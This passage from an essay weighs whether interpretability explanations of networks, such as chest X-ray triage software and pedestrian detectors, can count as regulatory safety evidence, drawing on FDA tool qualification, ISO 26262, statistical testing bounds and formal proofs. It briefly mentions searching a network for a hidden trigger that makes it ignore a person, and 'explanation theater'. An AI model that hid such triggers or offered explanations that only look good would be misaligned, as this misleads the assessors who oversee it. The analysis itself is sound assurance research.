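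Yavuz looked for alternative explanations inside real language models by testing all 4,096 combinations of 12 neurons. The questions needed two steps, such as getting from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to its capital. Copying the 12 neurons' activity from a question about the first step made the models rank "France" above "Paris". This worked for 28 of 32 questions, while copying the activity of random neurons never did. A few of the 12 neurons were often enough, and for 17 of the 28 questions, two groups with no neurons in common could each change the ranking. Such alternatives were more frequent when the model was less confident in its answer. The effects carried over to rephrased questions but were much weaker on different ones, so the 12 neurons explain the answers to particular questions, not two-step reasoning in general.

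Two different explanations of a network can both be correct. A pedestrian detector might be able to recognise people by their legs alone or by the outline of their head and shoulders alone. Two researchers could each find one of these methods and describe it correctly, but both explanations would be incomplete. If an engineer disabled one method, the other would take over, so the engineer might wrongly conclude that the disabled one was unimportant.

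Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique, and note that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different things but make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise treats explanations as models that are good if people can use them to answer their questions. This view is reasonable for an engineer who wants ideas for new tests. For an assessor, it depends on where the explanations differ, because they may differ on exactly what the assessor wants to know, such as whether the X-ray network uses a hospital's lettering.

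### Repeating the analysis

A number called the seed determines the random weights an autoencoder starts training from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and compared the resulting units. They counted two units as the same if both their input and output weights pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). With two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, only 30% of about 131,000 units appeared in both. With nine autoencoders for a smaller model, about 35% of one autoencoder's units had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

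Some of the units that appeared only once had excellent descriptions. One run on the X-ray software could therefore produce a clear unit for hospital lettering, and the next run could miss it. A manufacturer who filed only the second list could leave out that unit without intending to mislead the regulator.

Later findings about the unstable units are more encouraging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable units carry most of the information a model needs for its predictions. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text. As a group, they reflect a consistent structure that each autoencoder divides up differently. This only partly reassures a safety assessor, because a shortcut could well be a rare, superficial pattern.

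Stability also depends on how many units can be active at once. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of units were stable when the limit was 64, and almost none were when it was 256. Statistics from a single run predicted quite well which units would be stable (0.869 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), so a manufacturer could mark the doubtful ones without training many autoencoders. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, also reports units that change with the seed. But a measure of how the causal effects were localised stayed stable across networks trained from different seeds, so broad claims may be easier to repeat than lists of named units.

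Circuits have the same difficulty. The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* repeatedly drew new samples from the same set of examples and searched for a circuit each time. The average overlap was 0.56, and it rose to about 0.8 when the examples were rephrased or newly generated. The paper tentatively suggests 0.8 over at least 100 samples as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Two circuits of 90 connections each would have to share 80 of them to reach 0.8.

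Makou and colleagues argue that low overlap between circuits can be harmless. They extracted 75 circuits for the copying task from five models, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also worked on common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They conclude that the search returns one of many interchangeable circuits. A manufacturer could follow their advice by repeating the search and reporting only the connections that recur.

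The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems to describe "the general logic of the AI system". In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) changed the analyst's settings instead of the words and reached a less comfortable result. Mahale took seven choices an analyst has to make, such as how to switch off a part, and used only options from published software. This gave 15,840 combinations for one behaviour of GPT-2 small, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a standard statement about which layers were responsible and how many parts were involved.

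Two statements chosen at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. Standardising the measure of success, the most influential choice, reduced this to 59.4%. The most common statement, at 41.1%, attributed the behaviour to many parts in early layers, and the next, at 28.5%, attributed it to a few parts in late layers. Mahale proposes that a manufacturer file a statement only if at least 80% of the defensible settings, and preferably 90% or 95%, lead to it.

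The 73.2% figure probably exaggerates how much competent analysts would disagree. A third of the circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits got only about half the examples right, so a careful analyst would not file them. The largest circuits all pointed to early layers, so some of the disagreement came from differences in size. But among circuits of the same size, with up to 2,000 connections, the statements still disagreed 34% to 58% of the time. Only the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections always agreed, and those are too large for anyone to read. Mahale studied one model and one task, and has planned but not yet run a second.

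A standards body could make explanations more repeatable by prescribing every setting, but that would not make them accurate, just as two thermometers with the same design fault can give the same wrong reading. To find out whether a method is accurate, researchers have to test it on a network whose workings they already know.

### Networks with a known mechanism

Makou and colleagues trained small networks on a task with two rules. After one cue, the network had to copy a word from the text, and after the other it had to answer from memory. They disabled parts of the networks and confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts in six of them. Their method for finding and comparing circuits then detected the difference in all six, which supports their claim that it would have detected separate mechanisms for common and rare words if they existed. MIB also includes a network that researchers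 trained to contain a particular circuit.

Networks with planted mechanisms are far smaller than commercial ones, and researchers chose the mechanisms to be clear. A method that finds a planted mechanism might miss one that developed naturally. Even so, testing on these networks is the most convincing kind of test available, because the explanation can be checked against a known mechanism.

Developers can also make networks easier to check by training them with most weights at zero, as OpenAI did, because smaller circuits allow exhaustive tests. Yavuz could try every combination of 12 neurons, but 30 neurons would have over a billion combinations. But small circuits are not always unique, as the network with six hidden neurons shows.

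### What the two industries ask of a measuring tool

Regulators and engineers already have procedures for deciding whether to trust a new measurement method. The FDA, for example, runs a voluntary programme to qualify medical device development tools, which are methods, materials or measurements that companies use to assess a device. The developer states the tool's context of use (what it measures, for which devices and for what purpose) and supplies evidence that it works in that context. Once the tool is qualified, FDA reviewers accept its results in that context without asking each manufacturer to justify the tool again. Qualified tools include a questionnaire on heart failure symptoms and the Apple Watch's record of an irregular heartbeat.

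The FDA does not appear to have qualified any method that examines the inside of a neural network. A manufacturer may still use an unqualified method, but has to justify it in its own submission. A realistic context of use for such a method would be checking whether a network that detects collapsed lungs on frontal chest X-rays relies on lettering in the image, whereas "explaining neural networks" would be far too broad.

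The developer could test such a tool by training networks on X-rays in which lettering gives away the answer, and others on X-rays in which it doesn't. Analysts would then use the tool without knowing which network was which. Suppose they found the shortcut in all 59 networks that had it. If the tool's true detection rate were only 95%, the chance of this would be:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%

The developer could therefore say with 95% confidence that the tool finds the shortcut in more than 95% of such networks. Measuring false alarms would require a similar number of networks without the shortcut. This would be much cheaper than a clinical study, but the published autoencoder studies of chest X-rays do not appear to include such a test.

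Under ISO 26262, vehicle developers have to consider whether a fault in a tool could put an error into a safety-related part or hide one that is already there. If it could, they ask how likely another step in their process is to prevent or catch the error. The answers place the tool at one of three confidence levels. Developers have to qualify the tool unless it is at the lowest level, where no further evidence is needed. They can do this in four ways: a record of successful use, an assessment of how the tool's makers developed it, a validation of the tool itself, or proof that its makers followed a safety standard. For the most dangerous functions, ISO 26262 favours the last two.

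Suppose an engineer uses an interpretability tool to show that a car's pedestrian detector does not depend on the colour of people's clothes. If test drives cover the same question thoroughly, they will probably catch any error in the tool's result, so the engineer need not qualify the tool, but it then adds little. Manufacturers most want to rely on the tool when its explanation is the only evidence, but then nothing else will catch an error, so the tool needs the strictest qualification.

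Mahale found that one of the seven search procedures in a published software library crashed on the library's own standard task. An engineer would notice that crash, but a more serious problem is that interpretability software can run without any fault and still give an answer that depends on its settings. An engineer can validate a compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a chip, because the programming language has a specification that defines what the compiled program must do. Nobody has specified what a correct explanation of a pedestrian detector would be. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating claims about networks' internals, but they still list evaluation among the field's open problems.

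Premise 2 therefore fails at present for an explanation of a whole network. No current method can show that its account of the X-ray software is nearly complete, that no contradictory account would pass the same tests, and that another analyst would reach it too. A manufacturer would have a much better chance of showing a narrower claim, such as that swapping one group of neurons between X-rays changes the flag as predicted in more than 90% of pairs. By the formula for the size of the X-ray test, this would take about 238 pairs if the true rate is 95%, a margin of 5 points, and about 1,050 if it is 92.5%, half that margin. *Same behavior, different mechanism* likewise reports that an audit must be roughly four times as large each time the margin halves. A computer could run a thousand swaps in minutes. The manufacturer would have to choose the group, the prediction and the kinds of X-ray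 in advance, and the result would apply only to those kinds.

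## Whether an accurate explanation would count as evidence of safety

Suppose interpretability research improves until premise 2 holds, and a manufacturer can show that its explanation of a network is accurate and nearly complete. Premise 3 is that such an explanation would help answer the questions the authority still has after testing.

### How much a clean test record shows

Suppose the pedestrian detector misses a fraction p of the people it encounters, and the encounters are independent of one another. The chance that it misses nobody in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. An engineer who has seen no misses cannot conclude that p is zero, but can rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining value satisfies:

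(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, an engineer who sees no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 300 million test miles and the 59 test networks in earlier sections both follow from this rule.

If the target is one missed pedestrian per million encounters, the detector must complete 3 million encounters without a miss. One miss raises the requirement to about 4.7 million, and two misses raise it to 6.3 million.

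Deaths are much rarer than misses. According to US government figures, drivers killed more than 7,300 pedestrians in 2023 and covered about 3.2 trillion miles, which is one death per 440 million miles. To show that its vehicles do no worse, a manufacturer would need to drive them about 1.3 billion miles without a pedestrian death. The fleet of a hundred vehicles in the earlier example would take 60 years to drive that far. A company with thousands of vehicles could do it much faster, but only after the authority had allowed them on the road.

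The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 uses a wheelchair. A test with 3 million encounters would include about 300 wheelchair users. If the detector missed none of them, the test would show only that it misses fewer than 1% of wheelchair users. That upper limit is 10,000 times the target, but the gap would not be visible in the overall figure.

The X-ray software is much easier to test, because its target is a few misses per hundred, and a few hundred positive X-rays are enough to measure that. But the results of a clinical test may not hold at hospitals whose patients or X-rays differ from those in the test, and the manufacturer may not know which differences matter.

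### Two ways an explanation might help

One way an accurate explanation could count as evidence of safety is by justifying conclusions about conditions that nobody tested. Suppose an engineer wants to test whether a detector spots people across ten colours of clothing, ten kinds of light, ten backgrounds and ten postures. Showing a miss rate below 1% in each of the 10,000 combinations would take 300 trials without a miss per combination, or 3 million in all. If an accurate explanation shows that the detector uses a person's outline and ignores colour, the engineer can stop varying colour and run 300,000 trials instead. But if the explanation is wrong about colour, the engineer will have skipped the tests that would have exposed the mistake.

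The second is by revealing a shortcut. The best-known shortcut in chest X-rays is the chest drain, or chest tube, a sign that doctors have already treated the collapsed lung. These invented figures show what happens to the test results:

| | Collapsed lungs | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 700 | 665 | 95% |
| Without a drain | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 875 | 87.5% |

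Now suppose a hospital buys the software and only 10% of its collapsed lungs already have a drain. The sensitivity there is:

0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 70% = 72.5%

The network is the same, but the mix of patients has changed. The 95% confidence interval from the original test runs from 85% to 89%, so the large sample would make the manufacturer confident in a figure that is badly wrong for this hospital. Worse, the patients without drains need triage software most.

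*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports this problem in a real network. The network learned from a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain. On a ranking measure on which guessing scores 0.5, the network scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 on collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 on those without.

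### Whether a subgroup test would have found the drain

If someone had recorded which patients had drains, the problem would have been easy to find without knowing anything about the inside of the network. With the invented figures above, about 35 collapsed lungs with a drain and 35 without would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Hospitals and researchers often don't record drains, however, and subgroup tests miss whatever the records leave out, as *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) also points out. CheXpert, another large public collection of chest X-rays, came without drain labels, so *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a second network to spot drains, starting from a subset that other researchers had labelled.

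Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the drain problem without a label or an explanation of the network. A radiologist looked through the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The researchers then checked whether a computer could have found the same pattern. They grouped the X-rays of collapsed lungs by the activity in the network's last layer, and compared a group with many errors to a group with few. In the high-error group, 17% of the X-rays had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group.

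In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) improved this method and found the drain again. They also found that drains accounted for much of an unexplained difference in accuracy between men and women, which was no longer significant when they tested on equal proportions of drains. For another condition, atelectasis (in which part of the lung loses its air), the network probably relied on heart monitor cables. Among the X-rays without atelectasis that they checked, 95% in the worst-performing group showed these cables, compared with 10% in the best-performing group.

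These methods use the network's internal activity only to sort images into groups, and a person then looks at each group and guesses what its images have in common. The methods also need the network to make mistakes. If every X-ray of a collapsed lung in the test data shows a drain and no other X-ray does, a network that looks only for drains makes no errors to study. Module-level explanations have an advantage here, since a researcher can find a unit that responds to drains even if the network has never made a mistake.

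Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) come close to demonstrating this in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They assembled 1,152 CheXpert X-rays in which the presence of a chest drain perfectly predicted a collapsed lung. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 units on the activity of an existing X-ray network, kept the 120 units that best separated collapsed lungs from other images, and had a language model describe each one. Without labels showing which images contained drains, the language model identified units for drains, heart-monitor leads, text printed on the image and the black borders.

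Fel and colleagues then trained a classifier that was not allowed to rely on these units. They divided the cases into four groups (with and without a collapsed lung, with and without a drain) and measured accuracy on the group where the classifier did worst. An ordinary classifier got 33.3% right in its worst group, and one trained on balanced data got 56.0%. Some versions of the corrected classifier matched or beat the one trained on balanced data.

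The experiment relied on human knowledge more than it first appears. One version of the instructions told the language model to look for tubes and drains, and the more general version still mentioned medical equipment. The researchers worked out the correction from a separate, balanced set of X-rays and chose its settings using drain labels. Each group in the final test had only 25 patients. Identifying the units is still impressive, because a manufacturer could repeat that step on X-rays that nobody has labelled for drains.

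A unit or module that responds to something suspicious may also have no effect on the network's answer. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found an attention head that attended to text in the corner of a chest X-ray more than to the lungs in 62% of 200 images. When they erased the text, the head's attention to the lungs rose by about 50% in those images. They disabled the head in two networks trained to diagnose chest X-rays. The answer changed for 5% of images in one network and 0.5% in the other, and changes were no more common in images where the head had attended to text. Disabling two more heads as well gave the same null result.

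Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network also stores the text elsewhere, and that tests of its output cannot detect the problem. A simpler interpretation is that the diagnosis doesn't depend on the text. An engineer could test this without access to the inside of the network by erasing the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes. An assessor should ask for that result before worrying about the head.

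In each of these cases, a test on particular images is needed to show whether the suspected shortcut does harm. An explanation can suggest that test, and may be the only thing that does when the shortcut always appears alongside the condition in the data. In the invented example, the 70% sensitivity would still have to be measured on X-rays of patients without drains.

### Why an explanation cannot easily provide a failure rate

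An assessor of the pedestrian detector wants a rate, such as one miss per million encounters. An explanation could in principle supply one. If it is detailed enough to predict the network's output, an engineer can treat it as a second, simpler program and analyse that program instead. For any set of encounters:

P(network fails) ≤ P(explanation predicts failure) + P(network and explanation disagree)

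This holds because whenever the network misses a pedestrian, the explanation either predicts the miss or predicts a detection and so disagrees with the network. Each miss therefore counts towards at least one of the two terms on the right.

The first term may be easy to calculate if the explanation is short. The trouble is the second. Suppose the engineer proves that the explanation predicts at most one miss per two million encounters. To reach the target of one per million, the engineer must also show that the network and the explanation disagree at most once per two million encounters. By the rule of three, this takes:

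3 ÷ 0.0000005 = 6 million encounters without a disagreement

Testing the detector directly would have taken only 3 million encounters. A less accurate explanation would not help, because if it disagreed with the network in 1% of encounters, the bound would be at least 1%, which is 10,000 times the target.

One advantage of counting disagreements is that it doesn't require labels. In a direct test, somebody has to establish where the pedestrians were, but a computer can count disagreements just by comparing two outputs, so a manufacturer could use any video that its vehicles record. The video would still have to include enough rare situations, and the explanation would have to predict the output unaided, which the lists of units from the driving studies cannot do.

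### Proofs built on explanations

The objection depends on the engineer estimating the disagreement by sampling. A mathematical proof could instead bound it for all inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this with 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, that output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The researchers worked out from the weights that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next one down, and copies whatever it attends to.

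They used this explanation to prove minimum accuracies. Since there are only 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, they could also run the networks on all of them and compare. The table gives averages over the 151 networks:

| Method | Accuracy guaranteed | Calculations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Proof using part of the explanation | 95.31% | 34 million |
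| Best shorter proof, using the whole explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The proof in the second row takes about four million times less computation than trying every input, but it is less impressive as evidence of safety. It guarantees only that the failure rate is at most 4.7%, while the true rate is 0.08%. By the rule of three, an engineer who tested 64 random inputs and saw no failures could claim the same 4.7% limit, though with 95% confidence instead of certainty.

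Gross and colleagues explain why the guarantees are loose. Every explanation leaves small unexplained amounts in the weights, which look like noise. These mostly cancel out in practice, but the proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. Even in a single-layer network, the worst-case error can be orders of magnitude larger than the real error. The researchers suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why the noise cancels.

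Later researchers extended the approach to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Its proof ran three times faster than trying all 14,400 possible pairs, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Two earlier teams had published conflicting explanations of such networks, and neither led to a useful guarantee. A proof can therefore show that one explanation is better than another, which the tests in the previous section often could not. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a formal proof for a layer that earlier explanations of another arithmetic network had treated as a black box.

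Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched image networks for circuits whose output provably stays close to the full network's when the image changes slightly. On a network that recognises traffic signs, an ordinary search took a tenth of a second per circuit, but only 28% of its circuits passed the check. With their method, all the circuits passed and were hardly any larger, but each took about 16 minutes to find. These guarantees cover only tiny changes to chosen images, and a pedestrian who turns around changes the image far more than that.

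Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, showed that the autoencoders and transcoders that stand in for a language model's layers are fragile. In one example, the strongest units for a request about cultivating a pathogen related to pathogens, but after a slight rewording they related to workplace culture. Ladner and Althoff then bounded the mismatch between a layer and its stand-in. Retraining an autoencoder for GPT-2 reduced this bound by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest units were guaranteed to stay among the strongest after a slight rewording. Part of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its own prediction for 21% of the single-word substitutions.

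The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI safety, has addressed the sampling problem most directly. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any examples. For the same amount of computing, their estimates were sometimes over 100 times more accurate than sampling, and the advantage grew as the event being estimated became rarer, which is what a vehicle assessor would want. However, their networks were untrained, with random weights, and the inputs were random numbers drawn from a bell curve.

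Even if these methods may eventually work on trained networks and larger ones, they would still need a precise definition of the task. Gross and colleagues could define every possible input and its right answer, but nobody can write a formula for all the images that contain a pedestrian, or say how often each will occur on Ohio's roads. A proof about the detector would apply to a mathematical description of street scenes, and the manufacturer would have to test whether real streets fit that description.

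### How medicine treats mechanisms

Regulators of medical products have long had to decide how much weight to give an explanation of how a product works. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, Alex John London (2019) uses this history to argue against demanding explanations from AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium stabilises mood, though good trials justified using both drugs. London adds that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so people who insist on a plausible mechanism may trust treatments that don't work.

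In the late 1980s, doctors knew that patients who had irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those heartbeats. They expected the drugs to save lives. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died within an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. The explanation of how the drugs worked was accurate, but it left out something else that they did. An incomplete module-level explanation could fail in the same way.

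London's argument is strongest when the patients in the trial resemble the patients who will get the treatment. When they don't, knowing the mechanism helps doctors decide whether the result applies to their patients. American law lets the FDA infer from trials in adults that a drug works in children, if the disease and the drug's effects are similar enough in both. The agency usually also wants some data from children, for instance on the dose.

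In *Across the Boundaries*, the philosopher Daniel Steel (2008) discusses why this reasoning seems circular. To know that the mechanism is the same in children, researchers must seemingly have studied children already, in which case they don't need to extrapolate. Steel answers that they need only compare the stages at which the two groups are likely to differ. If children and adults are known to process a drug differently in the liver, researchers can check the liver and skip the other stages.

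Neural networks are in some ways better suited to this than drugs. A hospital in Ohio runs the same weights as one in Texas, so the images can differ between them but the mechanism cannot. If an explanation identifies a group of neurons that detects the edge of the lung, an engineer could check whether that group responds normally to the Ohio hospital's X-rays, and a few hundred unlabelled images might be enough. This check would be weaker than a clinical test in Ohio, but better than assuming that the Ohio hospital is like the Texas one.

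The FDA already accepts some evidence from models of how a system works. In 2008 it agreed that developers of automatic insulin pumps could replace animal tests, but not trials in people, with a simulator that calculates how glucose and insulin move through the bodies of patients with type 1 diabetes. The agency's guidance *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) describes how manufacturers should justify such models. They should state what question the model will answer, how much the decision will depend on it, and how serious a wrong decision would be. The more that depends on the model, the more evidence the manufacturer needs that the model's predictions are right.

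A module-level explanation could go through the same steps. Modest evidence of its accuracy would be enough if a manufacturer used it only to choose extra tests, but the agency should expect very strong evidence if the manufacturer wanted to use it to justify skipping a clinical test. This is an analogy, because the guidance covers models based on physics or other first principles and excludes machine learning.

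The FDA has gone furthest in accepting explanations as evidence when a treatment is designed for a single patient. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare, often fatal genetic disease using a gene-editing therapy made for his particular mutation. A therapy made for one patient can't be tested in a trial with hundreds. Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, then two of the FDA's leaders, described a new route for such cases in *FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway* (2025). The developer has to identify the specific abnormality, show that the therapy targets it, know how the disease progresses without treatment, confirm that the edit succeeded, and show that the patient improved.

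The last two conditions are about results, so a good explanation is not enough, although the name might suggest it is. The FDA accepts much less clinical evidence than usual because the patients are so few and the mechanism is so well understood. Neither reason applies to the X-ray software, since hospitals take millions of chest X-rays a year and the manufacturer can easily test on several hundred. The situations that matter most for the pedestrian detector, such as a child in a cardboard costume, are closer to the rare disease case.

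### A place in the safety case

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems* (Ward and Habli, 2020) offers a reusable argument for including interpretability in a safety case. The developer has to argue that the interpretability method and the format of its results both suit the time, the setting and the audience. An explanation that helps an engineer before the product goes on sale could be useless to a radiologist with a queue of patients.

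The pattern supports the claim that a system is interpretable enough, so someone still has to connect that claim to a hazard. Lee and colleagues classify the arguments that can do this, and one type is causal or explanatory. For example, the claim might be that a detector will also find people in coats of untested colours. The evidence would be an experiment in which swapping the modules that carry colour never changed a detection, and the argument would be that colour can't affect the output by any other path. That argument is the hardest part to defend, because it depends on the explanation being complete.

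The value of an explanation varies a good deal from claim to claim:

| Claim about the pedestrian detector | Main evidence | What an explanation could add |
|---|---|---|
| It misses no more than a stated share of pedestrians | Test drives and simulation | Very little, because it does not supply a rate |
| The tests include the conditions most likely to cause misses | Analysis of earlier errors | Features that the network depends on, each of which suggests a test |
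| The colour of clothing makes no difference | Tests on recoloured images | A reason to expect the same for untested colours |
| No hidden trigger makes it ignore a person | Checks on the training data | A search inside the network, which could find a trigger but not rule one out |

Seth and Sankarapu consider evidence from inside a network necessary for claims like the one in the last row, but such evidence may still be insufficient. Fel and colleagues trained a network on pictures of birds and used a standard technique to remove information about the background from one layer. Two simple detectors then scored 0.44 and 0.59 at telling land from water, where guessing would score 0.5, so the information seemed to be gone. But a more flexible detector scored above 0.98 on the same layer, and the simple detectors worked again two layers later. An assessor who had seen only the first two scores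 would have wrongly concluded that the background information had been removed.

*The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan et al., 2026) describes what an assessor needs from a safety argument for AI in industrial machinery. The assessor should be able to examine each claim, argument and piece of evidence separately, find the gaps quickly, and judge the risk without retesting the whole system. Claims therefore have to be precise enough to measure, such as "swapping this group of neurons changes the flag in at least 90% of pairs" rather than "the network attends to the lungs." Under the EU's AI Act, the notified body can also have access to the model, so it could repeat the experiment itself.

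Locherer and colleagues also want manufacturers to keep checking their claims after the product is in use. In their example, a system that detects people counts the successive frames in which it misses someone, and five in a row show that a claim in the safety case no longer holds. A manufacturer could monitor an explanation similarly by counting how often the network departs from what the explanation predicts. A fleet on public roads would soon have the millions of encounters this requires, and nobody would have to label them.

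Premise 3 therefore holds for some claims but not others. An accurate explanation can help show that the tests were well chosen and give a reason to believe that a result extends a little beyond the conditions tested. UN rules and ISO/PAS 8800 leave room for both uses in a vehicle's safety case. But assessors care most about how often the product fails, and the explanation adds almost nothing to the evidence for that unless someone can prove a bound on its disagreement with the network.

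### Proposals for mechanistic auditing

*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) proposes that auditors routinely examine networks' internals. It envisages a role for certification bodies, insurers and large buyers as well as public regulators. An insurer might set its premium after checking how robust a network's safety-critical circuits are, and a hospital might require traceable circuits in its contracts. The paper also calls for developers to design networks for such audits from the start, with sparse connections, separable parts and permanent logs of which circuits produced which output.

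This would give manufacturers a commercial reason to explain their networks, which the medical and vehicle rules don't, but also a reason to produce explanations that only look good. Sengupta and colleagues call this danger "explanation theater". An insurer needs to worry about it less than most, because it can compare its premiums with its claims, while a hospital that buys one X-ray program has no similar figures to compare.

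*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* divides an audit between technical auditors and experts in the field where the system will be used. The experts define the safety property. The auditors find the relevant circuits, confirm what they do, and explain the findings in the experts' terms, with an estimate of how much of the behaviour the findings cover. If the developer corrects a fault, the auditors check that the correction lasts and has no side effects.

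For the X-ray software, a radiologist would state that the flag must not depend on a chest drain. The auditors would look for modules that respond to drains and swap their activity between X-rays to see whether the flag changes. If the flag changed, the manufacturer would retrain the network, perhaps with a method like Fel and colleagues', and the auditors would search again. They would need more than one kind of detector, given what happened with the birds. The manufacturer would then collect X-rays of collapsed lungs without drains, measure the software's sensitivity on them, and report it in its application. The FDA could judge that figure without seeing the audit.

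## Whether module-level explanations could supply traceability

Unlike test evidence, traceability must let an auditor follow a requirement through a manufacturer's files to a particular piece of the design. In a learned component, that piece is the whole network. If researchers could divide the network into accurately described modules, the auditor might be able to follow the requirement to the module that meets it. Whether this works depends on what medical and vehicle engineers expect of a part.

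### Items, units and safety classes

*Medical device software* (2006), the International Electrotechnical Commission standard usually known as IEC 62304, sets out how manufacturers should develop and maintain medical software. It does not cover validation of the finished device, so a manufacturer could follow it exactly and still sell a program that fails to detect collapsed lungs.

In IEC 62304, a software item is any identifiable part of a program, and a software unit is an item that the manufacturer does not divide further. Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, stresses that the manufacturer decides where to stop dividing, so a unit can be a single function or a whole package. It advises manufacturers to keep dividing until a developer could write each unit without making significant design decisions.

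The amount of work depends on the worst harm the software could do. MathWorks, which sells engineering software, lists the activities for each safety class, including these:

| Activity | Class A (no injury possible) | Class B (non-serious injury) | Class C (death or serious injury) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Design the architecture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Design each unit in detail | No | No | Yes |
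| Write and verify each unit | No | Yes | Yes |

A missed collapsed lung can kill, so the X-ray software probably belongs in class C, though its manufacturer might argue for class B because a specialist still reads every image.

A second edition of IEC 62304 is in preparation and will replace the three classes with two levels, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). IntuitionLabs reports that the July 2026 working draft puts its AI guidance in an annex that adds no mandatory requirements.

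### From a hazard to a test

Part 6 of ISO 26262 has similar rules for car software. The current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), has one clause on designing and writing software units and another on verifying them. The recommended methods depend on the automotive safety integrity level, which runs from A to D (highest risk).

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, describe how engineers set a safety goal for each hazard and refine it step by step into requirements for the software. Here is an invented example for a conventional emergency brake, which uses radar and has no learned component:

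| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car hits a stopped vehicle because it brakes too late |
| Safety goal | The car brakes in time when a collision is imminent |
| Functional requirement | Brake fully when the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds |
| Technical requirement | The radar supplies the distance, the closing speed and whether the reading is valid |
| Software requirement | Request braking if the reading is valid and distance ÷ closing speed is below 1.5 seconds |
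| Unit | A function of about ten lines |

The link between the last two rows can be as simple as a comment above the function that gives the requirement's number. The engineer then tests the unit on cases with known answers:

| Test | Reading valid | Distance | Closing speed | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 20 m | 0 m/s | Do not brake |
| 2 | Yes | 14 m | 10 m/s | Brake (1.4 seconds) |
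| 3 | Yes | 20 m | 10 m/s | Do not brake (2 seconds) |
| 4 | No | 14 m | 10 m/s | Do not brake |

Test 1 checks that the function doesn't divide by zero. The engineer checks whether four tests are enough by measuring structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests have run. Statement coverage counts the lines that ran, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision. Tests 1 to 3 achieve full statement and branch coverage. A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires evidence that each condition can change the decision by itself. MC/DC therefore also needs test 4, in which the invalid reading alone prevents braking. Verifysoft, which makes coverage tools, says on its page *ISO 26262 Road Vehicles* that the standard highly recommends statement coverage at levels A and B, branch coverage from level B upwards, and MC/DC at level D.

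Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, explain why engineers trace between requirements and code. Often somebody forgot to implement a requirement that leads to no code, while code that leads back to no requirement may be unnecessary or may do something nobody wanted.

### Where the chain breaks

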